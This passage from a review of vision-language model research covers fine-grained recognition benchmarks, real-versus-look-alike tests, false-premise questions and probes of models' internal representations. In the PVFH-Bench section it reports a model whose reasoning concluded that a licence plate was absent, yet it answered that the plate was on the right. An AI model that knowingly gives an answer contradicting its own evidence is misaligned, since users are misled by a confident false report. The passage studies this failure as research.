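Problems with the labels caused a larger part of the drop. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and some are labelled with the wrong name. After the team relabelled the pictures and accepted the name of any object present, GPT-4o's score with all 1,000 names rose from 74.7% to 81.3%.

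This study excluded most wild animals because people without expert training can't label them reliably. It also included a check for problems this omission might hide, using 159 photographs of the weasel family that an expert had relabelled. The original labels matched the expert's for only 70% of the photographs. GPT-4o scored 84% against the expert's labels. It recognised every weasel and domestic ferret and 38 of 40 minks, but only 5 of 28 polecats, which look very like ferrets and are their wild ancestors.

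SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type matching model, recognised 22 of the 28 polecats, so the photographs contained enough information to identify most of them. Some of that information may have been in the surroundings, which people also use to tell the two animals apart.

### Fine-grained knowledge beside general ability

Ghosh and colleagues, who gave the example of the deadly mushroom, made the most detailed study of what makes a VLM good at such tests. They tested 15 VLMs of 7 to 13 billion parameters on four collections: flowers (6,149 photographs), cats and dogs (3,669), dishes of food (25,250) and ImageNet. Each question had five options, with the wrong names chosen by the method of Geigle and colleagues. They kept only 5,457 photographs from ImageNet, for which earlier human checks of models' mistakes supplied convincing wrong answers. They did not test birds, cars or aircraft separately.

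They then compared each model's average on the fine-grained benchmarks with its average on eight general ones, which include questions about diagrams, mathematics and university subjects. The two often diverged. CogVLM and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT both scored about 48% on the general benchmarks, but 77.3% and 58.1% on the fine-grained ones. Someone choosing a model for a plant-identification app by its general score could miss a 19-point difference in fine-grained performance.

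Scores also varied by collection. LLaVA-1.5 scored 70.9% on ImageNet and 69.4% on food, but only 50.7% on flowers and 46.3% on cats and dogs. The best model, Qwen2-VL, scored between 82.3% and 92.3% on all four.

To find where such gaps come from, Ghosh and colleagues trained their own versions of LLaVA-1.5, changing one part at a time, a method called ablation. Each row in the table adds one change to the row above, except for Qwen2-VL, which is included for comparison. The general score is an average of three benchmarks.

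| Version | Fine-grained | General |
|---|---|---|
| No training on captions | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| Connector trained on captions | 57.9 | 41.2 |
| Newer language model (Qwen2 for Vicuna) | 63.0 | 48.3 |
| Stronger encoder (DFN-CLIP for CLIP) | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Language model also trained on captions | 73.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 87.9 | 62.4 |

Averaged over several versions, the newer language model added about 7.5 points to both the fine-grained and the general score. The stronger encoder and the extra caption training together added 10.4 points to the fine-grained score but only 1.6 to the general one, so a developer who looked only at general benchmarks would see little reason to use either.

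A stronger encoder needs a connector that can pass on what the encoder detects. Without caption training, the stronger encoder raised the fine-grained score by only 2.8 points on average and lowered the general score by 2.5.

Caption quality made little difference. Ghosh and colleagues compared short captions from the web, averaging 10 words, with detailed descriptions written by people, averaging 169. With the detailed captions, the fine-grained score was 1.6 points lower. This gap is probably noise, since the team's own rerun of the LLaVA-1.5 recipe scored 1.4 points below the released model.

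One possible reason is that a long description can cover the lighting, the background and the colour of a dog's coat without ever giving the breed. An experiment by Geigle and colleagues fits this explanation. They replaced a quarter of a small VLM's caption data with ImageNet pictures of 500 kinds of object. When the captions named the object ("a picture of a Keeshond"), accuracy on those 500 kinds rose from 53.7% to 58.8%. When another model wrote the captions, often with a broader word such as "dog", it rose only to 55.1%. The captions with exact names brought no improvement on 500 other kinds (52.5% before, 50.8% after), so the model had learned particular names without getting better at telling similar things apart in general.

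The best model in the ablations still scored 14.5 points below Qwen2-VL. Little of this gap comes from the last stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, because repeating that stage on Qwen2-VL with LLaVA's data lowered its score by only 2.4 points. Ghosh and colleagues think the gap is mainly due to the amount of earlier training, which used 1.4 trillion tokens for Qwen2-VL and 200 to 400 million in the ablations. This is plausible, but they didn't have the resources to test it.

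All 15 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) drew 1.01 million questions from 13 collections and included newer models such as GPT-5.4. They found that VLMs still trail models built specifically for fine-grained recognition, so the weakness Ghosh and colleagues measured persists in newer models.

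### Not knowing the name or not seeing the difference

A person who has never heard of a Keeshond can't name one, but can see at once that it differs from a Samoyed. Another person may know both names but be unable to tell the dogs apart in a photograph. All the tests so far would mark both people wrong. A correct answer to a hard naming question is good evidence that a model can see the difference and knows the names, but a wrong answer doesn't show which of the two is missing.

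When the encoder alone scores well above the full VLM, as Ghosh and colleagues found for most of the models they compared, much of the error comes from how the rest of the model connects what the encoder detected to a name.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Boosting the Power of Fine-Grained Visual Recognition*, found the same problem in Idefics2, an 8-billion-parameter VLM. The model lacked a reliable link between an animal's appearance and the name of its breed. It could describe how pet breeds differ when given their names, and its internal representations still separated photographs of the breeds almost as well as its encoder's did.

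The proposed remedy, a model called Finedefics, uses descriptions to link photographs with names. For each collection, a language model first lists the features that distinguish the kinds, such as wing shape for aircraft. A VLM then reports those features for every training photograph, and a language model condenses the result into five sentences. Training then moves the internal numbers for a photograph, its description and its name closer together, and moves those for the descriptions and names of three similar kinds further away. A final round of training on questions and answers teaches the model to use these links when it replies.

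| Collection | Idefics2 | Finedefics |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 58.0 | 72.9 |
| Birds | 47.2 | 57.6 |
| Aircraft | 56.2 | 63.8 |
| Flowers | 72.8 | 89.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 81.3 | 92.2 |
| Cars | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| Average | 65.9 | 76.8 |

The gain of about 11 points partly reflects Finedefics's training on other photographs from the same six collections, which Idefics2 did not have. A fairer comparison is with a version trained on the same photographs and names but without the descriptions. That version averaged 72.7%, so the descriptions account for about four points of the gain. He and colleagues also expect their model to have trouble learning new kinds, which would matter to anyone whose products change every month.

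### Comparing two photographs

A model doesn't need to name an object to judge whether two photographs show the same thing. In *Same or Not?*, Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used this principle to build a training set called TWIN and a test called FGVQA.

TWIN contains 561,000 pairs of photographs of household objects such as vases, speakers and vacuum cleaners. The photographs come from customer reviews on Amazon, so "the same object" means the same product in different homes, from different angles and in different light. The objects match in 123,000 pairs and differ slightly in the other 438,000, for instance in the shape of an armrest. CLIP shortlisted similar-looking products, and people picked the hardest pairs. An image generator also produced altered copies of real products, such as a speaker without its red logo. Because images can be reused across pairs, the set needed only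 1,836 distinct objects and about 22,000 images.

During training, the model writes an explanation and then answers yes or no, without being told what the difference is. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

FGVQA has 12,000 questions from six sources: household objects, shop products, landmarks, works of art, birds, and other animals and plants. Half the questions show two photographs and ask whether they match. The other half show one reference photograph and three more, and ask how many of the three match it. Photographs of living things match if they show the same species. Random guessing would score 50% on the first type and 25% on the second, or 37.5% overall. The table gives overall accuracy and the results for four of the six sources.

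| | All six | Household objects | Shop products | Birds | Animals and plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.1 | 81.7 | 95.3 | 88.9 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.2 | 78.6 | 91.4 | 81.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 53.0 | 50.1 | 43.5 | 60.7 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B after TWIN | 67.0 | 67.3 | 61.8 | 75.1 | 73.7 |
| InternVL3.5 1B | 51.3 | 46.6 | 49.6 | 48.3 | 59.2 |
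| InternVL3.5 1B after TWIN | 54.2 | 49.8 | 55.6 | 52.1 | 58.0 |

GPT-4o comes fairly close to people, although the human figure comes from four people and only 20 questions per source. The small open models do much worse. TWIN raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 14 points and InternVL's by about 3, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

Training on TWIN raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on birds by 14.4 points, even though TWIN contains household objects and can't have taught the model the names of birds. Its earlier mistakes therefore can't all have come from not knowing the species. The encoder probably improved little, since a simple classifier trained on its output identified birds equally well before the TWIN training (72.3%) and after it (72.4%). It seems more likely that the model learned to make better use of details the encoder was already passing on.

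Some of the gain may come from a better understanding of the question. Marsili and colleagues had to define "the same object" in their prompts because models were treating two earbuds of different colours as the same. In a control experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-VL on 250,000 pairs, once with similar-looking mismatches and once with random ones, such as a mug and a fan. Random mismatches teach a model what the question means but require hardly any attention to detail. Training with them raised the average from 53.0% to 58.6%, and training with similar-looking ones raised it to 63.1%.

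Training with similar mismatches raised scores on household objects by 15 points, compared with one point for random mismatches. Easy wrong options make a poor test and, for this kind of object, poor training. For birds, training with random pairs worked slightly better than training with similar ones (68.5% against 66.9%), so harder pairs aren't better for every kind of object.

FGVQA measures more directly than a naming test whether a model sees a difference, but it doesn't fully isolate that ability. A model that can identify bird species can name each bird and compare the names. InternVL, for example, did slightly worse on animals and plants after training on TWIN. Marsili and colleagues read its answers and found that it had switched from naming the species to comparing visible features, such as feather colour, which worked less well in poor light or when something covered part of the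 animal. A wrong answer can also mean that the model failed to recognise one object from two angles, instead of missing a distinction between two objects.

### When the question names the look-alike

In all these tests the right answer was available and the question was neutral. But people's questions often contain mistakes, as when someone asks where the magazine is and the only thing on the bench is a newspaper. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how VLMs respond to such questions. PVFH stands for "premise-induced visual fixation hallucination", in which a false assumption in the question leads the model to treat a similar object as the one it was asked about.

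The test used 258 everyday photographs. For each one, the VLM Qwen3.5-Plus named an object that was clearly present and a similar-looking one that was absent. Each photograph had four questions. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, using the newspaper as the example. For the last two questions, a response is correct if it says the object isn't there or otherwise avoids accepting that it is.

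| Question | Average of ten models | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Plus with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.2 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Is the magazine in the image? | 76.0 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| Is the television in the upper or the lower half? | 71.9 | 93.8 | 63.2 |
| Is the magazine in the upper or the lower half? | 45.2 | 74.8 | 36.8 |

On the last question, the ten models accepted the false premise about 55% of the time, ranging from 25% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 98% for the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. The published average of 43.5% correct also counts five of the models a second time, with reasoning switched on. Resemblance alone misled the models in 24% of cases, and a false premise about an unrelated object misled them in 28%. Together these add up to 52%, close to the 55% for the two combined.

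The paired questions show whether a model could distinguish the two objects. In more than two-thirds of the cases where models that reason before answering accepted a magazine that wasn't there, they had correctly answered "no" when asked directly whether it was present. In those cases they could evidently name both objects and tell them apart, but failed to do so when the question assumed the magazine was there. A naming test or a comparison of photographs would not reveal this weakness. Yu and colleagues likewise found that misleading wording overrides visual evidence more easily than changes to the picture do.

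The 55% figure depends partly on what counts as accepting the premise. A person asked about the magazine might also describe where the newspaper is, assuming the speaker had used the wrong word. The question also offers only two answers, "upper" and "lower", and both are wrong. A second automatic grader, GPT-5.4-mini, was stricter with responses that corrected the user and then gave a position anyway, and under its grades the acceptance rate was 58%. A manual check found that 113 of 114 supposedly absent objects were absent. Qwen3.5-Plus may have had an advantage because it chose the pairs of objects. The second grader also ranked it first, but changing the grader doesn't remove an advantage that comes from the choice of questions.

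Reasoning made the problem worse, raising the acceptance rate from 39% to 60% across the five models that Wang and colleagues tested with and without it. It had helped slightly on O-Bench's questions about hidden parts. In one case the question was whether a licence plate was to the left or the right of a street sign. The reasoning text from Qwen3.5-Plus included the conclusion that the picture contained no licence plate, followed by a statement that an answer was required anyway and some guesses about which nearby signs the user might have meant. Its final answer was that the plate was on the right.

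## Telling real things from toys, replicas and pictures

A model that accepts "magazine" as the name for a newspaper has clearly made a mistake. Toy cars are a less clear case, because people often call them "cars". A VLM that answers "car" may have failed to detect that the object is a toy, or it may have detected this and given the usual short name.

Calling a toy carrot a "carrot" is sometimes correct. The robot trials in *VisCoP* (2025) use instructions such as "Place the carrot on the plate". The carrot, banana and aubergine in these trials are all toys. A robot that did nothing because the carrot was not real would fail the task.

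Pictures raise a similar problem. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) discusses an illusion with several cars at different distances. The question "Which car is largest?" could be about the shapes in the picture, which may all be the same size. It could also be about the cars they represent, in which case the farthest is the largest, because a distant car has to be bigger to fill the same area. Either answer can be correct, so neither is good evidence of what the model can see.

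### The same objects under four questions

Ju, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models’ Ability to Distinguish Between Objects*, photographed carrots, oranges, bell peppers, hands and artificial copies of them. They asked GPT-4o and 14 open models four questions and graded the answers by hand. They checked whether an answer was right about the object being real or fake only if it had named the object correctly. The table gives GPT-4o's results on pictures of a single object, in percent.

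| Question | Name right | Name and authenticity right |
|---|---|---|
| Broad question about what the object is | 98.6 | 64.8 |
| Choice of "carrot", "orange", "bell pepper" or "hand" | 100.0 | 49.3 |
| Request to label fake objects as fake | 95.8 | 56.3 |
| Clearest request for both name and authenticity | 100.0 | 71.8 |

The second question doesn't ask whether the object is real, and Ju and colleagues counted answers that didn't address this as "real". The 49.3% that GPT-4o and five other models scored therefore mostly reflects the choice of photographs. The percentages correspond to 71 pictures, and a program that named every object but never mentioned fakes would get the same score if 35 of the objects were real.

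GPT-4o scored 22.5 points higher on the same photographs when the question asked clearly about authenticity, so much of its apparent failure to spot fakes came from how it names things. It still got 20 of the 71 pictures wrong on the clearest question, so naming doesn't explain all of its errors. That result is better than guessing, but with so few pictures its true accuracy could be between about 60% and 80%.

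The study's most striking figures come from pictures with several objects, such as a mixture of real and fake oranges. GPT-4o still named the objects in nearly all of them, but its scores for authenticity were between 0% and 25%. The percentages imply only eight such pictures, so each one is worth 12.5 points. The scoring may also exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose a picture shows four oranges and counts as correct only if the model is right about all of them. A model that judges single oranges with 71.8% accuracy would then be expected to score

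0.718⁴ ≈ 0.27

or about two pictures in eight. The low scores therefore don't prove that a model judges an orange less accurately when there are others beside it. They do matter to anyone who needs a whole tray sorted without a mistake.

GPT-4o did much better at telling people from mannequins and from banners printed with pictures of people. It got 17 of 18 pictures right on one question and all 18 on another. Ju and colleagues report that large models detected clues such as stiff poses and unnatural textures, while some smaller models mistook realistic mannequins for people. A plastic orange may be harder to tell from a real one partly because it has no pose.

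### When the wording supplies the answer

Asking directly about authenticity avoids the naming habit, but a direct question can push a model towards one answer. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) showed this with pareidolia, the experience of seeing a face in something like wood grain or an electrical outlet. The study used 400 pictures in which people had seen a non-human face, such as an animal or cartoon face, and the models had to choose between "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other".

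Chen and colleagues changed the description of these categories while keeping the pictures the same. They also made control pictures without the face, either by cutting each picture into tiles and shuffling the tiles, or by replacing the picture with a patch of its average colour. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 answered "human", in percent.

| Wording | Face-like picture | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
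|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 11.0 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| Each name explained as a kind of face | 59.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Broader explanations and a hint that there may be a face | 96.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With the middle wording, the answer becomes rarer as the face disappears, so it depends on the face. With the last wording, LLaVA-1.5 gives almost the same answer to every picture. Someone who tested only the face-like pictures might have concluded that the hint made the model better at noticing faces.

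Another small model, Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters, answered "human" for 51.2% of the face-like pictures and for every plain patch under the middle wording. It gave the same answer when there was no picture. Newer and larger models may not behave this way, but the method would also suit a test of toys. A model's answer of "toy" for a toy car is informative only if the model gives that answer less often for real cars and blank pictures.

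CLIP, which always has to pick one of the captions, had a related problem. With one caption per category, the ViT-B/32 version labelled 86% of the shuffled pictures "human", because the caption for "other" meant "none of the above" and gave CLIP almost nothing to match. When Chen and colleagues gave "other" several concrete captions, such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face", the figure fell to 22%.

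### From real to look-alike in CLIP

Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, used the same version of CLIP for the most direct test of real things against look-alikes. Their collection, RoLA (Real or LookAlike), has about 500 pictures of real things and 700 of look-alikes, which include toys, sculptures, drawings and chance resemblances. The 16 categories are 12 kinds of animal plus cars, bikes, houses and aeroplanes.

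For each picture, CLIP chose between two captions, one for the real thing and one for the look-alike. The category was given, so CLIP only had to decide whether a picture showed a real car or something resembling one. The table uses "car" as the example, but the scores cover all 16 categories. The last column gives the accuracy after a correction explained below.

| Caption for the real thing | Caption for the look-alike | Correct (%) | After correction (%) |
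|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a real car | An image of an object that looks like a car | 81 | 89 |
| A photo of a car | An image of an object that looks like a car | 78 | 89 |
| car | An image of an object that looks like a car | 58 | 77 |
| A photo of a real car | An artificial car | 74 | 88 |
| A photo of a real car | A photo of a car pareidolia | 59 | 92 |
| A photo of a real car | car pareidolia | 61 | 94 |

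About 700 of the 1,200 pictures show look-alikes, so a program that always answered "look-alike" would score about 58%. CLIP does no better than that with the weakest wordings, but changing only the wording raises its score to a fairly good 81% with the best pair.

A search experiment by Cohen and colleagues helps explain why the bare word "car" works so badly. They used CLIP to search a large collection of web pictures, and people judged the five best matches for each query. The real thing appeared in 23% of the results when the query was only the category name, compared with 66% when "a photo of a real" came before the name. CLIP therefore matches the plain name to drawings and models at least as well as to real things, and people use such names for all of these too.

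To find out whether CLIP's image encoder had detected more than the captions revealed, Cohen and colleagues looked for a consistent difference between real things and look-alikes. In this version of CLIP, the list for each picture, called its embedding, has 512 numbers. For every category k, they averaged the embeddings of the look-alikes and subtracted the average for the real things:

dₖ = mean look-alike embedding − mean real embedding

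The result is a direction, a set of changes to the 512 numbers that leads from the typical real car to the typical toy, statue or drawing of one. To test cars, however, they left out the direction for cars and averaged those of the other 15 categories:

d = (1/15) × (sum of dᵢ over the 15 other categories)

This average worked on cars, so it must reflect something that look-alikes of cars share with look-alikes of dogs, spiders and houses. Cohen and colleagues multiplied each picture's embedding by the direction, number by number, and added up the products, without using any caption. They labelled the picture a look-alike if the total was at least 0.22. This was right 87.8% of the time, better than the best pair of captions.

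They then combined the direction with the captions. CLIP's choice between two captions depends on the difference between their embeddings, so the correction replaces part of that difference with the learned direction:

new difference = (1 − α) × (look-alike caption − real caption) + 2α × d

α sets how much the direction counts relative to the captions, from 0 (captions only) to 1 (direction only). For "car pareidolia", an α of just 0.12 raised accuracy from 61% to 94%. The best result, about 95%, came from mixing a single caption with the direction at an α of about 0.75.

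This is strong evidence that the captions were the main obstacle. The encoder's output already contained most of the information needed to tell real things from look-alikes, and the correction didn't change the encoder. Studies of models' internals have found other cases where information is present but not used.

The 95% is probably somewhat high, because Cohen and colleagues tried several thresholds and values of α and reported the best result. A larger problem is that RoLA puts drawings and toys in the same group. A drawing differs from a photograph almost everywhere, whereas a well-made toy car may differ from a real one only in its wheels and the surface it stands on. Much of the direction's success could therefore come from drawings and statues. Cohen and colleagues varied materials, colours, viewpoints and lighting to reduce accidental clues, but the overall scores don't show how well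 CLIP separates toy cars from real ones.

Moving embeddings along the direction also changes the captions that a program generates from them. The caption for one picture of a spider changed from "A close-up of a spider's web" to "Handmade sculpture of a spider". The same method made the program describe a real cat as ceramic, so the shift changes the caption whether or not the new one is true. It would improve captions only if something else first identified the pictures of look-alikes.

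ViT-B/32 is also a small model from 2021. Later encoders may separate real things from toys better, and a VLM that writes answers can follow a question in a way that CLIP can't. RoLA's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a current chat model would mistake a toy for the real thing.

### Printed tools under a robot's camera

A model can also fail to recognise both a copy and the thing it imitates. In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi, 2025), a robot arm held a camera above ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects. Software cut each object out of the picture, and eight open VLMs described it in a few words.

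Some descriptions of the printed objects were badly wrong. Mistral 3.1 described a black wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling, and LLaVA 1.6 described a black bolt as a firearm with a visible barrel and grip. A robot relying on either description could badly mishandle the object.

Tavella and colleagues scored the descriptions with several automatic measures. CIDEr compares the wording with a description written by a person, and higher scores mean closer agreement. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well the description fits the picture.

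| Model | CIDEr, real | CIDEr, printed | CLIPScore, real | CLIPScore, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 1.43 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| SmolVLM2 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

CIDEr fell for all eight models, while CLIPScore barely changed. Judged by CLIPScore alone, the models would have seemed to describe both sets equally well. CLIPScore relies on ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that did so poorly on RoLA's captions, so it may share some of the weaknesses it is supposed to detect.

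GPTScore, which measures how probable a language model finds a description given the correct one, also missed serious errors. Scores closer to zero are better. The description of the bolt as a firearm scored −3.86, almost the same as LLaVA 1.6's average for real tools (−3.79) and much better than its average for printed objects (−5.52). Tavella and colleagues think the description's fluent, detailed wording inflated its score. ROUGE, a simpler count of shared words, was not a dependable way to detect errors either, since it rose for four of the eight models on the printed set.

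Tavella and colleagues conclude that VLMs rely heavily on surface features such as texture and material. This is plausible, but only the hammer, the screwdriver and the adjustable wrench appeared in both the real and printed sets. Six of the ten printed objects were nuts or bolts, and the real set had none. The models might have misidentified a metal wing nut too. Scores also varied widely within each set of ten, so the size of the drop for any one model is very uncertain. Printing a copy of each real tool would show much more clearly how much the plastic matters.

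### A photograph on a conveyor belt

A picture of an object poses a simpler problem for a robot than a replica does, because there is nothing to pick up. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *PointVLA* with a two-armed robot that packs laundry detergent from a conveyor belt. They replaced the detergent with a photograph of it on a screen lying on the belt. The screen looked much like a real package from the robot's overhead camera, though it looked quite different from the side.

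OpenVLA and DexVLA, two VLAs that use ordinary camera images, reached for the photograph. DexVLA kept trying to grasp it because the picture looked the same after each failed attempt. PointVLA, which is DexVLA with an added point cloud (a set of positions in space measured by a depth camera), didn't reach for it. The point cloud goes to the part of the model that generates movements, while the VLM part still receives only ordinary images.

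The depth data are the most likely reason for the difference, because DexVLA and PointVLA are otherwise very similar. The trial is weaker evidence of what the VLM part of DexVLA recognised. It may have treated the photograph as detergent, or the robot may have learned in training to reach for that part of the belt. The robots were also unreliable with real detergent. On average, DexVLA completed 1.72 steps of a five-step packing task and PointVLA completed 2.36.

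Depth is a good clue when the look-alike is flat, like a picture. It would help much less with a plastic orange, which has the same shape as a real one. But it could show that a toy car is too small to be a real car.

### Toy cars, scale models and current chat models

Size doesn't distinguish a toy car from a collector's scale model, since both are small copies of a car, and they may be made of the same materials. No published test appears to measure whether VLMs can tell them apart. Both would count as look-alikes in RoLA, while tests of fine-grained car recognition measure whether a VLM can identify a car's make and model.

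There also appears to be no published test of how well 2026 chat models tell real things from toys. GPT-4o's 71.8% comes from a version released in November 2024, and its successors may do much better. The nearest recent evidence is PVFH-Bench, the October 2026 test by Wang and colleagues, in which ten models reported an absent look-alike as present 24% of the time. But its rules required pairs of names that can't both apply to the same object, such as "newspaper" and "magazine". "Car" and "toy car" don't clearly meet that condition, so the 24% can't be used as an error rate for toys.

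A test with scale models would also need a reliable way to decide the right answers. Fine paintwork, a display base or a scratched bumper might help, but whether something is a toy or a collector's model depends partly on what the maker intended and what the owner does with it. For some photographs, the correct answer would be that the picture doesn't contain enough information to tell. The test would have to include both "What is this?" and "Is this a toy or a collector's model?", because a vision-language model that answers "car" to the first may still get the second right.

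The distinction could matter for a home robot, which would have to decide whether an instruction to put the toys in a box includes the small car on the shelf. Nobody has measured how often a VLM would get this wrong.

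## Studies inside the model: what it sees, what it says, and whether it admits doubt

Cohen and colleagues examined the encoder's numbers and found that they contained more information about look-alikes than CLIP's choice of caption showed. Other researchers have looked inside complete VLMs for distinctions between similar kinds of object, information about what lies behind an object, and signs of doubt that don't appear in the answer.

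### How a probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers without changing the model. They record the list of numbers x that the encoder produces for each of many labelled pictures. For each possible name k, the probe learns a list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ. Given a new picture, it picks the name with the highest score:

score(k) = wₖ · x + bₖ

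The probe can only multiply and add, so it can do little recognition of its own. If it labels new pictures correctly, the encoder's numbers must already separate the kinds.

Suppose a VLM sees 1,000 photographs, half of toy cars and half of real ones, and 60% of its written answers are right. A probe on the encoder's output gets 85% right. The probe must therefore be right on at least 250 photographs that the VLM gets wrong. Probes at later stages can show where accuracy drops. The table shows two possible results, in percent correct (all the numbers in this example are invented).

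| Stage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 85 | 85 |
| Probe after the connector | 84 | 63 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 82 | 62 |
| Written answer | 60 | 60 |

In model A, the distinction is still present at the last layer and is lost only in the answer, so a clearer question might recover it. In model B, most of the distinction is lost at the connector, and rewording the question would probably not help.

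The researchers trained the probe on labelled pictures of exactly these kinds, and the VLM may never have had such training. A high probe score therefore shows that the information is present in the VLM, but not that the VLM uses it or can name it. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that the probe can't pick out by multiplying and adding.

### Four causes of confusion between similar kinds

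In June 2026, Yu and colleagues used probes to diagnose why VLMs confuse similar kinds and concluded that four causes act together. Encoders separate some kinds poorly, and models only weakly associate the names of kinds with how they look. The training that connects the encoder to the language model blurs some differences, and models have learned much more about some kinds than others.

Part of the evidence comes from two collections of aircraft pictures, one of ordinary photographs of 100 types and the other of images of 27 types taken from above. The table compares probes with the VLMs' multiple-choice answers, in percent correct.

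| Model | Ordinary photographs, probe | Ordinary photographs, answer | From above, probe | From above, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 62.5 | 58.8 | 94.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 62.1 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 55.7 | 92.3 | 96.0 | 71.3 |
| InternVL3 | 45.4 | 85.5 | 88.7 | 64.1 |

Yu and colleagues take the low probe scores on ordinary photographs as a sign that the encoders separate aircraft types poorly. But three of the four models answered far more accurately than their probes, which would be hard if the encoders had not passed on the information needed to tell the types apart. The two scores aren't comparable, though, because the probes had to choose among all the types and the VLMs only from a short list.

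Another comparison in the same study supports the diagnosis better. A linear classifier using a VLM's visual features correctly identified 78.9% of the aircraft, while a model built for such tasks identified 95.4%. For birds the gap was much smaller, 91.7% against 93.1%. Weak visual separation therefore looks like a serious problem for aircraft but a minor one for birds.

With the images from above, the probes scored 23 to 34 points higher than the written answers, even though the probes' task was harder. This is strong evidence that the encoders capture differences the answers don't reflect. Yu and colleagues think the training data contained too few such images for the models to learn which name goes with which shape. Further training on specialised images raised the models' scores substantially, which fits that explanation.

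To test the link between names and appearance directly, the team used models that can draw pictures as well as interpret them. They asked each model to draw a bird or an aircraft from its exact name, then ran a probe on the drawings. For UniWorld-V1, the probe's accuracy fell from 86.0% on real bird photographs to 64.9% on the model's own drawings, and from 62.8% to 27.0% for aircraft. For BAGEL, it fell further, from 82.4% to 36.6% for birds and from 53.7% to 13.3% for aircraft. The study gives two conflicting sets of figures for a third model, BLIP3-o, but accuracy drops sharply in both.

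A model that draws a generic airliner when asked for a Boeing 707-320 may not connect the name with the features that distinguish that aircraft, or it may just draw badly. A person can recognise a bicycle without being able to sketch one that would work, so the drawings exaggerate the problem by an unknown amount.

Alignment training, the stage in which the connector learns from captioned pictures, has a smaller effect. Yu and colleagues ran probes on LLaVA's visual features before and after this stage. They then repeated the stage with captions that named the exact kind of object. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

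| Collection | Before alignment | After ordinary captions | After captions with exact names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 79.8 | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Dogs | 81.2 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| Cars | 87.6 | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| Food | 94.3 | 93.4 | 94.3 |
| Clothes | 69.9 | 67.3 | 67.8 |

Alignment with ordinary captions lowered scores by 3.39 points on average, and using exact names instead reduced the loss to about 1.9 points. The benefit to LLaVA's answers was smaller. After fine-tuning, the version aligned with exact names scored only 0.7 to 1.2 points higher on birds, dogs and cars.

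This can be true even though Ghosh and colleagues found that training the connector on captions raised the fine-grained score by about five points. The training may blur small visual differences but still help the language model use the rest of the visual information.

LLaVA's results on birds also show why a probe's score isn't an upper limit. After fine-tuning, its written answers were right for 85.6% of the birds, while the probe on its original encoder output was right for only 79.8%. Either the probe missed some of the information or the fine-tuning improved the encoder.

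LLaVA's knowledge of bird species is uneven. On yes/no questions about individual species, it answered nearly 90% correctly for some and about 30% for others, well below the 50% it would get by guessing. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples of each species, it did well on all of them, so none was too difficult to learn. Yu and colleagues found almost none of these species in LLaVA's image training data. They infer that the unevenness comes mostly from the language model's training text, which is plausible, though they did not test this by changing that text.

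### Hidden objects and the merging of tokens

Many VLMs merge neighbouring visual tokens to shorten the sequence the language model processes. Qwen3-VL combines each square of four tokens into one. At the edge of the cereal box, two of the four might show cardboard and two a toy car's bumper. The merged token then has to represent both, along with any sign that the box is in front of the car.

*Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?* (Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma, 2026) points to this step as the most likely source of errors. The study first tested six VLMs on generated pictures of cluttered indoor scenes. Some questions asked which partly hidden objects would become fully visible if a named object were removed. Others asked for the smallest set of objects to remove to make a target fully visible, or what could be seen through an object if it were transparent.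 For comparison, the models also had to choose two objects to swap to put four objects in a given left-to-right order. Trained people graded every answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the six models.

| Model | Remove one object | Remove the smallest set | Make transparent | Swap two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 24.1 | 92.5 |
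| Qwen3.5-VL, 397 billion parameters | 22.9 | 35.8 | 24.8 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 14.9 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 67.6 |

The scoring explains part of the gap between the last column and the others. An occlusion answer had to list exactly the right objects, so naming two of three counted as wrong. Four objects allow only six possible swaps, so a random guess would be right about 17% of the time. Even so, a model that reliably worked out which object was in front of which would score well above 44%.

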